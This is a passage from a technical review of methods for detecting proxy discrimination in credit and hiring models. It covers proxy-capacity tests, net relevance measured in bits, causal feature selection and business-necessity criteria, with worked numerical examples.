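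In the school example, attendance alone gives a hint of the attribute. Chockler and Halpern use pet ownership and salary to show that a feature that reveals nothing alone can become informative when combined with another. In an invented version, a bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and in each group half own a pet and half earn a high salary. All the men with pets earn high salaries and all the men without pets earn low ones, while among women the two features are unrelated. Half of the pet owners and half of the high earners are women, so neither feature alone reveals an applicant's sex. But the 25 applicants who own a pet and earn a low salary are all women.

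A reviewer can test a set of features by training a model to predict the attribute from them, as Gillis did with whole mortgage applications. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model that the lender will deploy, so that both can find the same patterns. A linear model would find no pattern in the pet example, but a decision tree could.

Chockler and Halpern propose a more systematic check for a regulator that has allowed some inputs, such as salary, but not others. The regulator sorts applicants into buckets by their values on any set of inputs and checks whether the inputs it has not allowed reveal more about the attribute than the allowed ones already do. It divides the change in the group's share by the attribute's standard deviation and requires the result to stay below a chosen limit. In the pet example, women are 50% of low earners but 100% of low earners with pets.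 The change and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the result is one standard deviation.

Testing every set of features is difficult because forty features form more than a trillion subsets. As more features are combined, most groups of people with the same values soon become too small to support any conclusion. A reviewer can combine features that have an obvious connection, such as school and year of graduation, but nobody will anticipate every combination. Location data is especially hard to check this way. Weerts and colleagues note that some advertising systems can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is precise enough to tell the men's toilets from the women's.

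### Finding the most revealing part of a feature

A single feature can also reveal the attribute for many people and still score low as a proxy, because the usual measures of association average over everyone. Weerts and colleagues measured associations in the UCI Adult dataset, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, using a version of mutual information that runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. A person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.271 as a proxy for sex. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people in the "husband" category were men, and all but three of the 2,331 in the "wife" category were women. The score was low because other categories, such as "not in family", contain large numbers of both men and women.

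Sharma proposes a test of proxy capacity that looks for the most revealing part of a feature instead. Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the work and has patent applications pending on some of the methods. For one feature and one group, the test has three steps:

1. Divide the feature into ranges. For a category such as occupation, each value is its own range. For a number such as income, the ranges might be ten bands with equally many people in each.
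2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each range, and take the largest.
3. Compare that share with a threshold T. If it is at least T, the feature is a proxy.

The threshold depends on how common the group is. Let π be the group's share of everyone in the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in a given range belongs to the group are the overall odds, π/(1−π), multiplied by a number B. This number, the **Bayes factor**, is how many times more common the range is among group members than among other people. The reviewer chooses the B that a feature must reach, and converting the resulting odds back into a share gives

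T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19 and π = 0.2, the threshold is 3.8/4.6, or 0.826. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the group, and one income band contains 83 of them and 17 others. The group's share of the band is 0.83, just over the threshold. Equivalently, the band contains 41.5% of the group and 2.1% of everyone else, a ratio of about 19.5, which is just over B.

A fixed cutoff, such as calling a feature a proxy whenever some range is at least 95% one group, makes proxies hardest to find for the smallest groups. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. For a group that makes up half the population, the overall odds are 1, so the cutoff requires B = 19. For a group that makes up 3%, the overall odds are 0.03/0.97, so it requires a B of about 614. For a group that makes up 80%, it requires only 4.75. Fixing B instead of the share removes this imbalance.

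Wide ranges can bring the imbalance back. For a 3% group and B = 19, the threshold is 0.37. If a reviewer splits income into ten ranges with equal numbers of records, the group's share of a range cannot exceed 0.3, even if all its members fall into the same one. No numerical feature split this way could fail the test for that group. To make failure possible, the reviewer would need ranges that each hold at most about 8% of the records.

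Sharma compared the test with other measures on synthetic data, in which a group made up 20% of 10,000 records. One feature rose steadily with group membership. Another had a "local pocket", a band in the middle of its range where the group was concentrated. A third was a yes/no feature that was "yes" for only 1% of people, many of them group members. These are the averages when Sharma set the strength of the association to B = 40:

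| Feature | Largest share found | Correlation | AUC | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Local pocket | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

All three shares exceed the threshold of 0.826. Correlation does not detect the pocket, because the group is neither higher nor lower on average. It stays at 0.02 even at a strength of 100. Cramér's V, which measures association between categories on a scale from 0 to 1, responds to the pocket but barely to the rare value.

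The comparison makes the new test look slightly better than it is. The AUC for the pocket is low because Sharma ranked people by the raw value of the feature. A model that learned where the pocket lies would reach an AUC of about 0.72, so the prediction method that Weerts and colleagues recommend would have detected it. Sharma's test also missed the pocket at a strength of 19, where it estimated a share of 0.78. The true share was exactly at the threshold, and Sharma's estimates are deliberately cautious.

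On the Adult data with B = 19, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male, and "wife" and private household service as proxies for being female. Of the 242 people working in private household service, 94% were women. For race, the test identified several countries of birth. People born in the Philippines were 95% Asian or Pacific Islander, against a threshold of 37.9%, and people born in Haiti were 96% Black, against a threshold of 66.8%. Mutual information instead gave the United States the highest score of any birthplace for Asian and Pacific Islander people, because being born there makes membership of that group less likely.

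The test does not check for ranges where a group is unusually rare, but a model could still disadvantage that group by giving better scores to people in such a range. This omission does no harm when there are only two groups, since a range with few women is a range with many men. With several racial groups, a reviewer would have to check for such ranges separately.

### Choosing the required strength of evidence

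No rule sets the value of B. Sharma cites interviews in which people who work on fair lending complained that regulators had given them no concrete metrics. The choice of B can reverse the result. In census data from California, people recorded as "some other race alone" made up 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. With B = 3 the threshold is 0.28, so education is a proxy for belonging to this group, but with B = 19 the threshold is 0.72 and education easily passes the test.

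A feature can have a high B even when most people with that feature do not belong to the group. In the Adult data, people whose race was recorded as "other" made up 0.8% of the total, so a feature reached B = 19 when only 13.7% of the people with it belonged to that group. Birth in Ecuador exceeded this threshold, although only 27% of the people born there belonged to the group. A reviewer has to decide whether such a feature stands in for race or only makes membership of a rare group more likely, though still improbable.

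Sharma suggests basing B on features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, and using two values to sort features into low, medium and high risk. This would make decisions more consistent, but it treats existing practice as the standard, so it cannot show that an accepted feature is too revealing.

### Chance findings and estimated group labels

When a reviewer checks many categories, the largest group share can be high by chance alone. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, B is 3, and a reviewer checks 2,000 categories of 30 people each, all unrelated to the group. The threshold is 0.43, so a category fails if it contains 13 or more group members. This happens by chance about 0.3% of the time, which gives about six false alarms.

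Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of an interval that allows for sampling error in the share, and ignoring categories with fewer than 30 people. This rule excluded Laos and Cambodia from the Adult results. In the example above, the test would flag a category only if at least 18 of its 30 people were group members, and there would be almost no false alarms. But the reviewer would miss more real proxies. If the group's true share of the category were 50%, well above the threshold, the test would flag it only 18% of the time. Checking a suspicious category on a second set of records works better where the lender has enough data.

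Lenders often do not know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, which gives each applicant a probability of belonging to a group. Averaging these probabilities makes the ranges of a feature that reveal group membership look less revealing than they are. In Sharma's example, the group makes up half the population, and the method assigns a probability of 0.9 to every member and 0.1 to everyone else. A range in which 95% of applicants are group members then appears to have 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and is not flagged at a threshold of 0.95.

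The solution is to lower the threshold in the same way. If members receive an average probability of μ₁ and others μ₀, the new threshold is Tμ₁ + (1 − T)μ₀. The correction is large when the method is less accurate. For example, if the group makes up 20% of the population and the average probability is 0.6 for members and 0.1 for others, the threshold falls from 0.826 to 0.51. For groups that names and addresses rarely identify, such as the Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients in the study by Cheng and colleagues, there may be little left to measure.

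To measure μ₁ and μ₀ for the correction, the lender needs a sample of people whose race it knows. The correction also assumes that the method's errors do not vary with the feature being tested. This assumption fails for postcode, the feature reviewers most often suspect, because the estimate of race already depends on the applicant's address. Tests that use estimated labels are therefore least reliable for postcode.

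### Comparing whole models

Sharma's test examines one feature at a time and cannot detect complex proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. In the pet example, women make up 50% of every category of both features, so both features would pass at any B above 1. Fagan, a law professor, proposes comparing whole models instead. If two models predict equally well, the lender should use the one with less **total proxy power**, which Fagan defines as the share of variation in the outcome that race explains indirectly, through the model's features. Suppose a model based on credit score, income and age predicts repayment with 95% accuracy and has a proxy power of 0.08. If a model based on an applicant's "digital footprint", such as their type of phone and e-mail address, is equally accurate but has a proxy power of 0.05, the lender should use the digital footprint model under Fagan's proposal.

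This comparison requires a measurable goal, such as repayment, and at least two finished models, but nobody has to decide which individual features are proxies. The result can differ by attribute, since the model with less proxy power for sex may have more for race. Fagan suggests averaging across attributes, but one group could still be made worse off for another's gain.

Fagan offers two ways to calculate proxy power. One multiplies each feature's correlation with race by its importance in the model and adds up the results. The other adds race to the model and measures the rise in R², the proportion of variation in the outcome that the model explains. If R² goes from 65% to 70%, the proxy power is 5%. Fagan suggests that courts might eventually settle on a cap of about this size and ignore differences between models that fall below it, but warns that R² can mislead, for instance when one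 model has many more features than the other.

The R² method has a more basic flaw. It measures how much adding race to the features improves the prediction, so the better the features already reproduce race, the less improvement it can find. In Fagan's own example, a bank predicts default perfectly from surname changes and the number of joint bank accounts, which matter only because they reveal divorce. Fagan calls them proxies for marital status. But R² is already 100%, so adding marital status cannot raise it, and the method gives the model a proxy power of zero. The multiplication method would give the same model a high score.

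The loan example with two postcodes has the same problem. Race alone explains 0.90% of the variation in default, and postcode alone explains 0.58%. Adding race to the postcode model raises R² by 0.32 percentage points. If the lender replaced postcode with a feature that matched race exactly, adding race would not raise R² at all. A lender could therefore meet a cap on this measure by finding a more accurate stand-in for race.

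## Testing whether a feature is relevant to the target

Proxy capacity, or how well a feature reveals the protected attribute, does not depend on what the model predicts. A lender also needs to know the feature's **raw relevance**, which is whether it helps predict default, and its **net relevance**, which is whether it would still help if the lender already knew each applicant's group.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to group P, of whom 10% default, and half to group Q, of whom 20% default. A feature takes the value "p" or "q". It matches the applicant's group 90% of the time and has no other link to default. Of the applicants with the value p, 90% belong to group P, so 11% default (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20). Of those with the value q, 19% default. The feature looks useful until the lender compares people within each group:

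| | Value p | Value q |
|---|---|---|
| Group P | 10% | 10% |
| Group Q | 20% | 20% |
| All applicants | 11% | 19% |

This feature has raw relevance but no net relevance, meaning that Y and X are dependent but Y ⊥ X | A. The same is true of postcode in the loan graph, which predicts default only through race. Income also correlates with race, but within each race, people with higher incomes default less often, so income has net relevance.

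### The Federal Reserve's description of a proxy

The US Federal Reserve used this distinction to define a proxy in its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The report raises the concern that a model may include a feature that does not itself help to predict repayment, but acts as "a substitute, or proxy" for some personal trait that does. Sharma takes the definition to require that the feature predict the target only through its association with the group. The report's wording is looser, since it says a feature has a "differential effect" if its contribution to the prediction comes "at least in part" from serving as a proxy. The stricter idea appears in a later staff paper, *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010). It describes a variable that, like the feature in the table, does not predict performance within any group and gets its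 power from "acting as a surrogate for group membership".

To look for such features, the Federal Reserve built its own credit-scoring model from a national sample of 301,536 credit records, which it matched to Social Security data on race, sex and age. It then estimated the model's weights again in two ways:

- The first used only one group, such as non-Hispanic white people. A feature that serves solely as a proxy for race should then lose nearly all its weight, because the sample contains no racial differences. But the sample is smaller, and the weights describe only the group in it.
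- The second used everyone but gave each group its own baseline risk during the estimation. This keeps all the data, but it assumes that groups differ only by a constant shift.

The Federal Reserve found that the new weights raised the average score of Black people by only 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the 19 features in the model had a correlation above 0.1 with race. Yet the average scores of Black and non-Hispanic white people differed by 28.3 points. So every feature in a model can pass this test while a large gap remains, because the test rules out only one explanation of the gap.

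The results for age were different. The average age of a person's credit accounts correlates with the person's own age, but its weights spread further apart in the models that controlled for age. If it had been a pure proxy, they would have moved much closer together. The scores of people aged 62 or older rose by 1.5 points on average, while those of people under 30 fell by 0.4. Among people of the same age, a long credit history was therefore a stronger sign of good repayment than its weights in the ordinary model indicated.

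Sharma objects that this definition makes a feature's status depend on the target, so the same feature may be a proxy in one model and not in another. But a test of relevance should depend on the target, since occupation may matter for predicting income and not for predicting a disease. Sharma's more serious objection is that the definition leaves out how much the feature reveals about the group.

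### Measuring relevance in bits

**Mutual information** measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If a share p of applicants default, the uncertainty about whether one of them will default is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Overall, 15% of applicants in the example default, which gives 0.610 bits. Someone who learns the feature has 0.601 bits of uncertainty left on average, so the feature's raw relevance is 0.009 bits. Someone who learns the applicant's group instead has 0.595 bits left, and learning the feature as well does not reduce this any further. **Conditional mutual information** expresses that last comparison:

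I(Y; X | A) = H(Y | A) − H(Y | A, X).

This is the feature's net relevance, which is zero here. It is zero exactly when the feature and the target are independent within every group. Unlike a correlation, it is nonzero for a within-group relationship of any shape.

The order of the variables matters. I(Y; A | X) measures how much information the attribute adds about the target for someone who already knows the feature. In the example, this is 0.005 bits. Like Fagan's R² measure, it shrinks as the feature gets closer to reproducing the attribute. Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning*, calls this the "shielding effect".

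Counting becomes impractical when a feature takes many values, so Mukhopadhyay trains two models. The first predicts the target from the protected attributes alone, and the second also uses the feature. For each person, the analyst divides the probability the second model gave to the actual outcome by the probability the first model gave it, then takes the logarithm. The average of these logarithms estimates the feature's net relevance. If the feature adds nothing, the two models give nearly the same probabilities and the average is close to zero.

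### The infogram

Mukhopadhyay's **infogram** is a chart that plots each feature as a point. The horizontal axis shows the feature's relevance, meaning how much a prediction model relies on it, and the vertical axis shows its "safety index", which is its net relevance given all the protected attributes together. Each score is scaled so that the highest-scoring feature gets a 1.

Features that score below about 0.1 on either axis fall in an L-shaped region. Those in the upright arm barely predict the target. Features in the bottom arm add little predictive information beyond the protected attributes, however well they predict the target on their own. Mukhopadhyay calls the features outside the L admissible, but advises analysts to consult experts before discarding the others.

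In one example, Mukhopadhyay used 45,222 records from the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, treating age, sex, race and marital status as protected. Capital gains, capital losses, occupation and education were admissible. A person's relationship to the head of the household predicted income well but had little net relevance. That makes sense, since sex and marital status together nearly determine whether someone is a "husband" or a "wife". A small decision tree that used the four admissible features was right 83.5% of the time, and adding relationship barely changed its accuracy.

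Mukhopadhyay also measured how much information each tree's predictions shared with the protected attributes, given the four admissible features. The result was 0.0004 bits for the tree without the relationship feature and 0.195 bits for the tree with it. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the four features determine the first tree's prediction exactly. The protected attributes therefore cannot add any information about that prediction, and the true value must be zero. The same would be true of a tree built on any four features that the analyst then declared admissible.

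### Why a relevant feature can still reveal the group

"Safety index" is a misleading name. Mukhopadhyay writes that admissible features share very little information with the protected attributes, but the index does not measure this. Suppose group P borrows only from one credit union and group Q only from another. The lender has one column that records both the credit union and whether the applicant's last payment was on time:

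| Value | Who has it | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| First union, on time | 80% of group P | 5% |
| First union, late | 20% of group P | 30% |
| Second union, on time | 80% of group Q | 12.5% |
| Second union, late | 20% of group Q | 50% |

The groups' overall default rates are still 10% and 20%. Within each group, people who paid late default far more often, so the column has a net relevance of 0.075 bits, about five times the 0.014 bits that group membership provides on its own. But the column also identifies every applicant's group. A blind model that receives it will estimate a risk of 12.5% for punctual borrowers in group Q and 5% for those in group P, as it would if it had received the group.

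The calculation of net relevance treats the attribute as already known, so attaching a copy of the attribute to any feature leaves that feature's net relevance unchanged. Low net relevance is a reason to reject a feature, but the reviewer cannot infer its proxy capacity from high net relevance and has to test that separately.

Occupation in the census data shows the problem on a smaller scale. It is admissible according to the infogram, but Sharma's test identified one of its values, private household service, as a proxy for being female. The result for relationship also depends on which attributes are protected. If sex were the only protected attribute, relationship would probably pass because it would still separate married men from single men, even though the value "husband" would identify men just as well.

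### Selecting features with independence tests

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, start from a list of features through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the prediction. They call these features admissible and take the list, L, as given. Their method, SeqSel, finds further features that a lender can add without opening other routes for the attribute's influence. It has three steps:

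1. Test whether each candidate feature is independent of the protected attribute, either on its own or given some combination of the features in L. Keep every candidate that is. Call this set C.
2. Test whether each remaining candidate is independent of the target, given L and C. Keep every candidate that is.
3. Reject the rest.

Suppose L contains only income, and the causal graph is the one from the loan example. If the requested loan size depends only on income, it passes step 1, because it gives no information about race beyond what income gives. Postcode fails step 1 because race affects it directly, but step 2 keeps it because it does not help to predict default once the model has income. The infogram rejects postcode because it has no predictive value of its own, while SeqSel keeps it for much the same reason, because an ideal model would ignore it.

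If the tests give the right answers, then

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(L = l))

is the same for every value a of the attribute. In other words, if an analyst sets the features in L by hand, changing the attribute does not change the distribution of predictions. The lender does not have to draw a causal graph to obtain this guarantee.

The guarantee requires some assumptions about causes. The main one is **faithfulness**, which means that causal influences never cancel out so exactly that they leave no trace in the data. The target must also not affect any of the features. Step 2 further assumes that the trained model is the best possible predictor from its inputs, and Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for features from this step relies on that assumption. A real model with an imprecise income figure, for example, will put some weight on postcode. In their experiments, several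 features from step 2 did contribute to the predictions. Galhotra and colleagues see this as a benefit for accuracy, but their guarantee no longer applies when it happens. A cautious lender could stop after step 1, since the features from step 2 add nothing to an ideal prediction.

SeqSel also needs data on the protected attribute, which many lenders do not have. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) proposes using decisions that auditors or customers have flagged as unfair. If the flagged people all belong to one disadvantaged group, two features that correlate only because both depend on the hidden attribute will not correlate among those people. The method therefore treats a correlation that disappears among the flagged cases as a sign that both features are proxies for that attribute. It works only if the flagged people all belong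 to one group.

### Thresholds and small groups

SeqSel may keep a feature only because the data are too sparse for the independence test to detect a link. A lower p-value cut-off requires stronger evidence of a link, which makes it easier for a feature to pass. Galhotra and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.05 and found stable results, with accuracy between 0.73 and 0.76 on a German credit dataset.

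A test is more likely to miss a link between a feature and the target when the group is small. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group, and six of them default. A feature splits the 30 into two halves, one with five defaults and the other with one. If the feature were unrelated to default, a difference at least this large would still occur about 17% of the time. A test at either cut-off would therefore find no link within the group, although the observed default rate is five times as high in one half as in the other.

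Running many tests creates the opposite problem, because some will show links that do not exist. In a simulation with 1,000 records, Galhotra and colleagues found that SeqSel wrongly dropped about five of 500 candidate features and about 47 of 1,000. Their faster version, GrpSel, tests a whole set of features at once and splits it in half only if the set fails. It made no such errors with up to 900 candidates and fewer than five with 1,000. On the German data, it needed 81 tests instead of 525. However, a joint test may miss one weakly revealing feature among hundreds, and the lender would then admit them all.

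Estimates of net relevance tend to be too high when a feature has many categories. Suppose a feature has 100 categories, all unrelated to default, and the lender has 5,000 applicants in two equal groups. Simple counting would give this feature a net relevance of about 0.03 bits on average, twice what group membership provides in the first example. Mukhopadhyay checks for this by simulating new outcomes from the model that uses only the protected attributes, so that the feature has no effect. Repeating this several hundred times shows how often chance alone produces a value as high as the one estimated from the real data.

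With millions of records, however, even a trivial amount of net relevance will pass such a check, so the reviewer also needs to set a minimum. The infogram's minimum of 0.1 is relative to the best feature. A feature with 0.02 bits of net relevance scores 0.2 and passes if the best feature has 0.1 bits. If the lender then buys data that include a feature with 0.3 bits, the first feature's score falls to 0.07 and it fails, although its net relevance has not changed. A minimum in bits avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide how much predictive value is enough.

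### Features that hide each other's value

Net relevance is what a feature adds for someone who already knows only the protected attribute. *Null importance* also defines a stricter kind of relevance, which is what a feature adds for someone who already knows all the other features. This measure can be misleading when features overlap. If an application lists both monthly and annual income, neither adds anything once the other is known. A reviewer who drops every feature that adds nothing will drop both, and the model will have no information about income.

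The standard importance scores have the opposite weakness, because they can rank a redundant feature highly. Mukhopadhyay simulated 50 features, of which only two determined the outcome and a third was a noisy combination of those two. The standard scores ranked all three as important, while the stricter measure correctly showed that the third added nothing to the other two.

Removing a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy has the same problem. When the Federal Reserve dropped one feature at a time from its model, the average scores of most groups moved by a point or less, because the remaining features contained much of the same information. The Federal Reserve described length of credit history as a strong predictor in its own right, but dropping the features that measured it lowered the model's KS statistic only from 73.0 to 72.8. This statistic is the largest gap, in percentage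 points, between the shares of bad and good payers who score below the same cut-off. A small loss may mean that a feature is irrelevant or that others can replace it, so a reviewer should also try removing related features together.

The order in which an analyst removes features also matters, because a redundant feature can become useful once the analyst removes a stronger one because it reveals the protected attribute. In *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrelevant features from redundant ones, which predict the target but add no information beyond the strongest features. Their algorithm keeps redundant features in reserve and brings back those that are independent of the protected attribute.

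A reviewer working by hand can get a similar benefit by retesting relevance after each removal. Suppose a lender removes income, and the model starts to rely more on savings and postcode. Both now improve a blind model's predictions, but only savings have net relevance, because they track income within each race. In the loan graph, postcode helps only because it tracks race.

### Features that are relevant in only one group

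Net relevance is an average over groups, so a large group can determine the result. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group P and 10% to group Q, and half of each group has a certain feature. In group P, 5% of people with the feature default, compared with 15% of those without it. In group Q, 20% default with or without it. The feature's net relevance is 0.019 bits, all of it from group P. A blind model that receives only this feature will predict a risk of 6.5% for everyone who has it and 15.5% for everyone who does not. Two members of group Q can therefore get very different estimates, although the feature does not help predict default in their group.

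If the feature mattered only in group Q, its relevance there would count for a tenth of the average, and the average could easily fall below the threshold. The reviewer should therefore calculate relevance within each group before averaging, as far as sample sizes allow. Neither of the Federal Reserve's two methods does this. One takes its weights from a sample of white people, which cannot show whether a feature works for Black borrowers. The other gives each group its own baseline but still gives the feature the same weight in all of them. The Federal Reserve found that its credit scores ranked risk correctly within every major group, but a score can do so even if some of its features are useful for only one group.

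The same feature value can predict opposite outcomes in different groups. In an example from Mukhopadhyay, the feature and the attribute are both like tosses of a fair coin. The target equals the feature in one group and is its opposite in the other. The feature's raw relevance is zero because the two patterns cancel out, but its net relevance is one full bit, enough to predict the target perfectly. A blind model cannot use the feature unless another feature reveals the group.

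## Deciding which group differences a feature may carry

Suppose a university runs two programmes, and neither considers an applicant's sex. The first admits 60% of its male applicants and 60% of its female applicants, and the second admits 20% of each. If 80% of men and 20% of women apply to the first programme and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 52% of men (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and 28% of women (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20). The overall gap is 24 percentage points, although neither programme has a gap of its own.

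A model that predicts admission from programme choice will reproduce this gap. Programme choice fails the non-descendant rule because sex affects it. If equal numbers of men and women apply, 80% of the first programme's applicants are men, so programme choice is also a fairly good proxy for sex. It has net relevance because, within each sex, applicants to the first programme are three times as likely to get in.

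None of these results settles whether the model may predict a lower chance for women. If programme choice is a legitimate reason for different predictions, the model needs no correction; otherwise, it is unfair by the full 24 points. An **allowable difference** is a difference between groups that someone has judged to be a legitimate reason for different predictions, and collecting more data cannot replace that judgement. Researchers have written this judgement down in several ways, which can give different results for the same model.

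### Paths that run through an approved feature

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy by its place in the causal graph and call its counterpart a **resolving variable**, one that the attribute influences in a way the reviewer accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows **unresolved discrimination** if the graph contains a path of arrows from the attribute to the prediction that does not pass through a resolving variable. If programme choice is resolving, the path sex → programme → prediction is acceptable. If the model also used applicants' hobbies, and sex affected those, the reviewer would have to approve the path through hobbies separately.

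Under this rule, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's viewpoint, every path from the attribute is objectionable until someone approves it. Their rule for proxies does the opposite and accepts every path that avoids a labelled proxy. An unexamined feature can therefore fail the first rule and pass the second. On a list of several hundred features, the choice of default may affect the result more than the judgements reviewers make.

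Approving a feature also approves any influence that reaches the prediction through it. Suppose the graph contains the path race → neighbourhood → income → prediction. Once income is resolving, the whole path is acceptable, even if it begins with housing segregation that no reviewer would defend. A model may also use postcode, which nobody approved, if race affects postcode only through income.

Even with an agreed list of resolving variables, data may not show whether a model passes. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, features, target and prediction can settle this in general. Suppose a model uses chess club membership, and the club's members are exactly the people who apply to the first programme. Sex may affect the choice of programme, whose applicants then join the club. Or sex may affect who plays chess, and players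 then choose that programme. The records would be identical in both cases, but only in the first does every path from sex to the prediction run through programme choice. Such a perfect match violates faithfulness, as do the graphs in the proof, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally when people design predictors.

### Comparing people who share the legitimate factors

**Conditional statistical parity** is a simpler approach that needs no graph. It requires Ŷ ⊥ A | L, where L is a list of legitimate factors like the one the SeqSel algorithm takes as given. The two-programme university meets this condition if L contains programme choice, because men and women have the same admission rate within each programme.

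Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) show in *Capuchin* how this comparison can go wrong. They describe two invented colleges and treat the choice of department as legitimate in both.

| | Department A | Department B | Whole college |
|---|---|---|---|
| College I, men | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32% |
| College I, women | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32% |
| College II, men | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 90 (44%) | 50% |
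| College II, women | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |

College I selects applicants by their hobbies, which differ between men and women. Its overall admission rates are equal only because the departments' opposite biases cancel out, and conditional parity correctly detects the problem. College II admits exactly the qualified applicants, who make up half of each sex. Yet men are admitted at higher rates in both departments, so conditional parity wrongly indicates discrimination.

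The error arises because both sex and qualifications affect which department an applicant chooses. Every man who applied to Department A was qualified, but a fifth of the women were not, so a comparison within the department is between men and women with different qualifications. If the reviewer adds qualifications to L, the false alarm disappears. A list for conditional parity should therefore include any legitimate factor that influences both the decision and another factor on the list.

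Salimi and colleagues propose **justifiable fairness**, which replaces the comparison with an intervention. SeqSel guarantees that once an analyst has set the features in L by hand, changing the attribute does not change the distribution of predictions. Justifiable fairness requires the same for every set of features that includes all of L. If an analyst could assign everyone in College II to Department A, half of the men and half of the women would still be qualified, so the college passes. College I fails because the same assignment would give men an 80% chance of being qualified and women a 20% chance.

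The condition covers sets larger than L because opposite biases could otherwise cancel out. Suppose L is empty, Department A admits all the qualified men who apply and nobody else, and Department B does the same for women. If half of each sex applies to each department, and half of each sex in each department is qualified, the college admits 25% of men and 25% of women. But when the analyst sets the department to A, the college admits half of the men and none of the women.

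A model satisfies justifiable fairness whenever every path from the attribute to the prediction passes through L, so this criterion usually agrees with the resolving-variable rule. Salimi and colleagues designed the criterion for people without a complete causal graph, but it still requires the list, and they write that only users can decide what belongs on it.

### Business necessity as a limit on each path

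Under US disparate impact law, once a plaintiff shows that a practice produces a gap between groups, the company can defend the practice as a **business necessity**. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), this term has no exact definition but roughly means that the business could not function without the disparity. Even if this defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that another system would meet the same need with less disparity.

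*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) treats business necessity as a causal concept, because a company that invokes it attributes the gap between groups to a particular mechanism. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI résumé screening, applies this idea by sorting the features that the protected attribute affects into two sets, one for business necessity and one for redlining. Liability then depends on which set transmits the gap.

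The rules about resolving variables and legitimate factors do not limit how strongly an approved feature may affect predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add such a limit. Let C(A, Ŷ) be the attribute's effect on the prediction along one path, and C(A, Y) its effect on the real outcome along the same path. They require

- C(A, Ŷ) = 0 if business necessity does not cover the path, and
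- C(A, Ŷ) = C(A, Y) if it does.

Suppose lower incomes raise one group's default rate by 3 percentage points, and the reviewer accepts income as a business necessity. A model fails if its predictions differ between the groups by 5 points because of income, although it would pass if income were simply a resolving variable.

This approach also connects independence and sufficiency, two group criteria that cannot both hold when outcomes depend on the attribute. A reviewer who allows no paths gets independence, which requires equal predictions across groups, while one who allows every path gets sufficiency, which requires predictions to reflect the groups' actual outcomes. Allowing only some paths gives a result between the two.

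Plečko and Bareinboim applied this to predictions of reoffending made by the company Northpointe for courts in Broward County, Florida. They imagined a court that allows differences due to age and sex but no other effect of race. Juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge accounted for 5.1 points of the gap in actual reoffending between white and non-white people, and for 7.7 points of the gap in Northpointe's predictions. The court did not allow differences through these features, so the standard was zero and the predictions failed. If the court had allowed them, the standard would have been 5.1 points.

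Race also had a direct effect of about 6 points on the predictions, but roughly zero on actual reoffending. "Direct" here means any effect that does not pass through the recorded features, so this does not prove that Northpointe's tool used race as an input. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that their imagined court's choice was arbitrary.

An allowed effect can also grow when someone turns a prediction into a decision. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 49% of female and 51% of male applicants. A model that uses only an applicant's sex predicts these rates correctly. If the company then hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%, it hires every man and no women. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish **weak business necessity**, which permits only the difference that already exists in the outcome, from **strong business necessity**,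 which also permits the increase caused by the cut-off. Under weak business necessity, the company could defend only 2 percentage points of the resulting 100-point gap in hiring rates.

### Allowable covariates in health research

Researchers who measure health disparities make a similar judgement when they decide what to adjust for. The US Institute of Medicine defines a disparity as a difference in the quality of care that does not result from access, clinical need, preferences or the appropriateness of treatment. Sun, Iwashyna and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Target Study and Target Trial Framework to Evaluate Intervention Effects*, note that people dispute parts of this definition, such as access and preferences. They adjust only for **allowable covariates**, which are features whose differences between groups they consider fair. They may use other features to estimate a treatment's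 effect, but not to define the disparity.

The epidemiologist John Jackson built this distinction into a method called causal decomposition analysis in 2021. The method estimates how much of a disparity would remain if an intervention removed group differences in one of its causes. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, use uncontrolled hypertension as their example, with more intensive medication as the intervention. They sort features into three kinds:

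- **Outcome-allowable** features, such as age and sex, define the disparity in blood pressure control.
- **Intervention-allowable** features, such as blood pressure at the start, may determine who receives more intensive medication.
- **Non-allowable** features, such as neighbourhood disadvantage, help to estimate the medication's effect but play no part in either definition.

To measure the disparity, the researchers calculate each group's rate at every combination L = l of the outcome-allowable features, then average the differences over one standard population:

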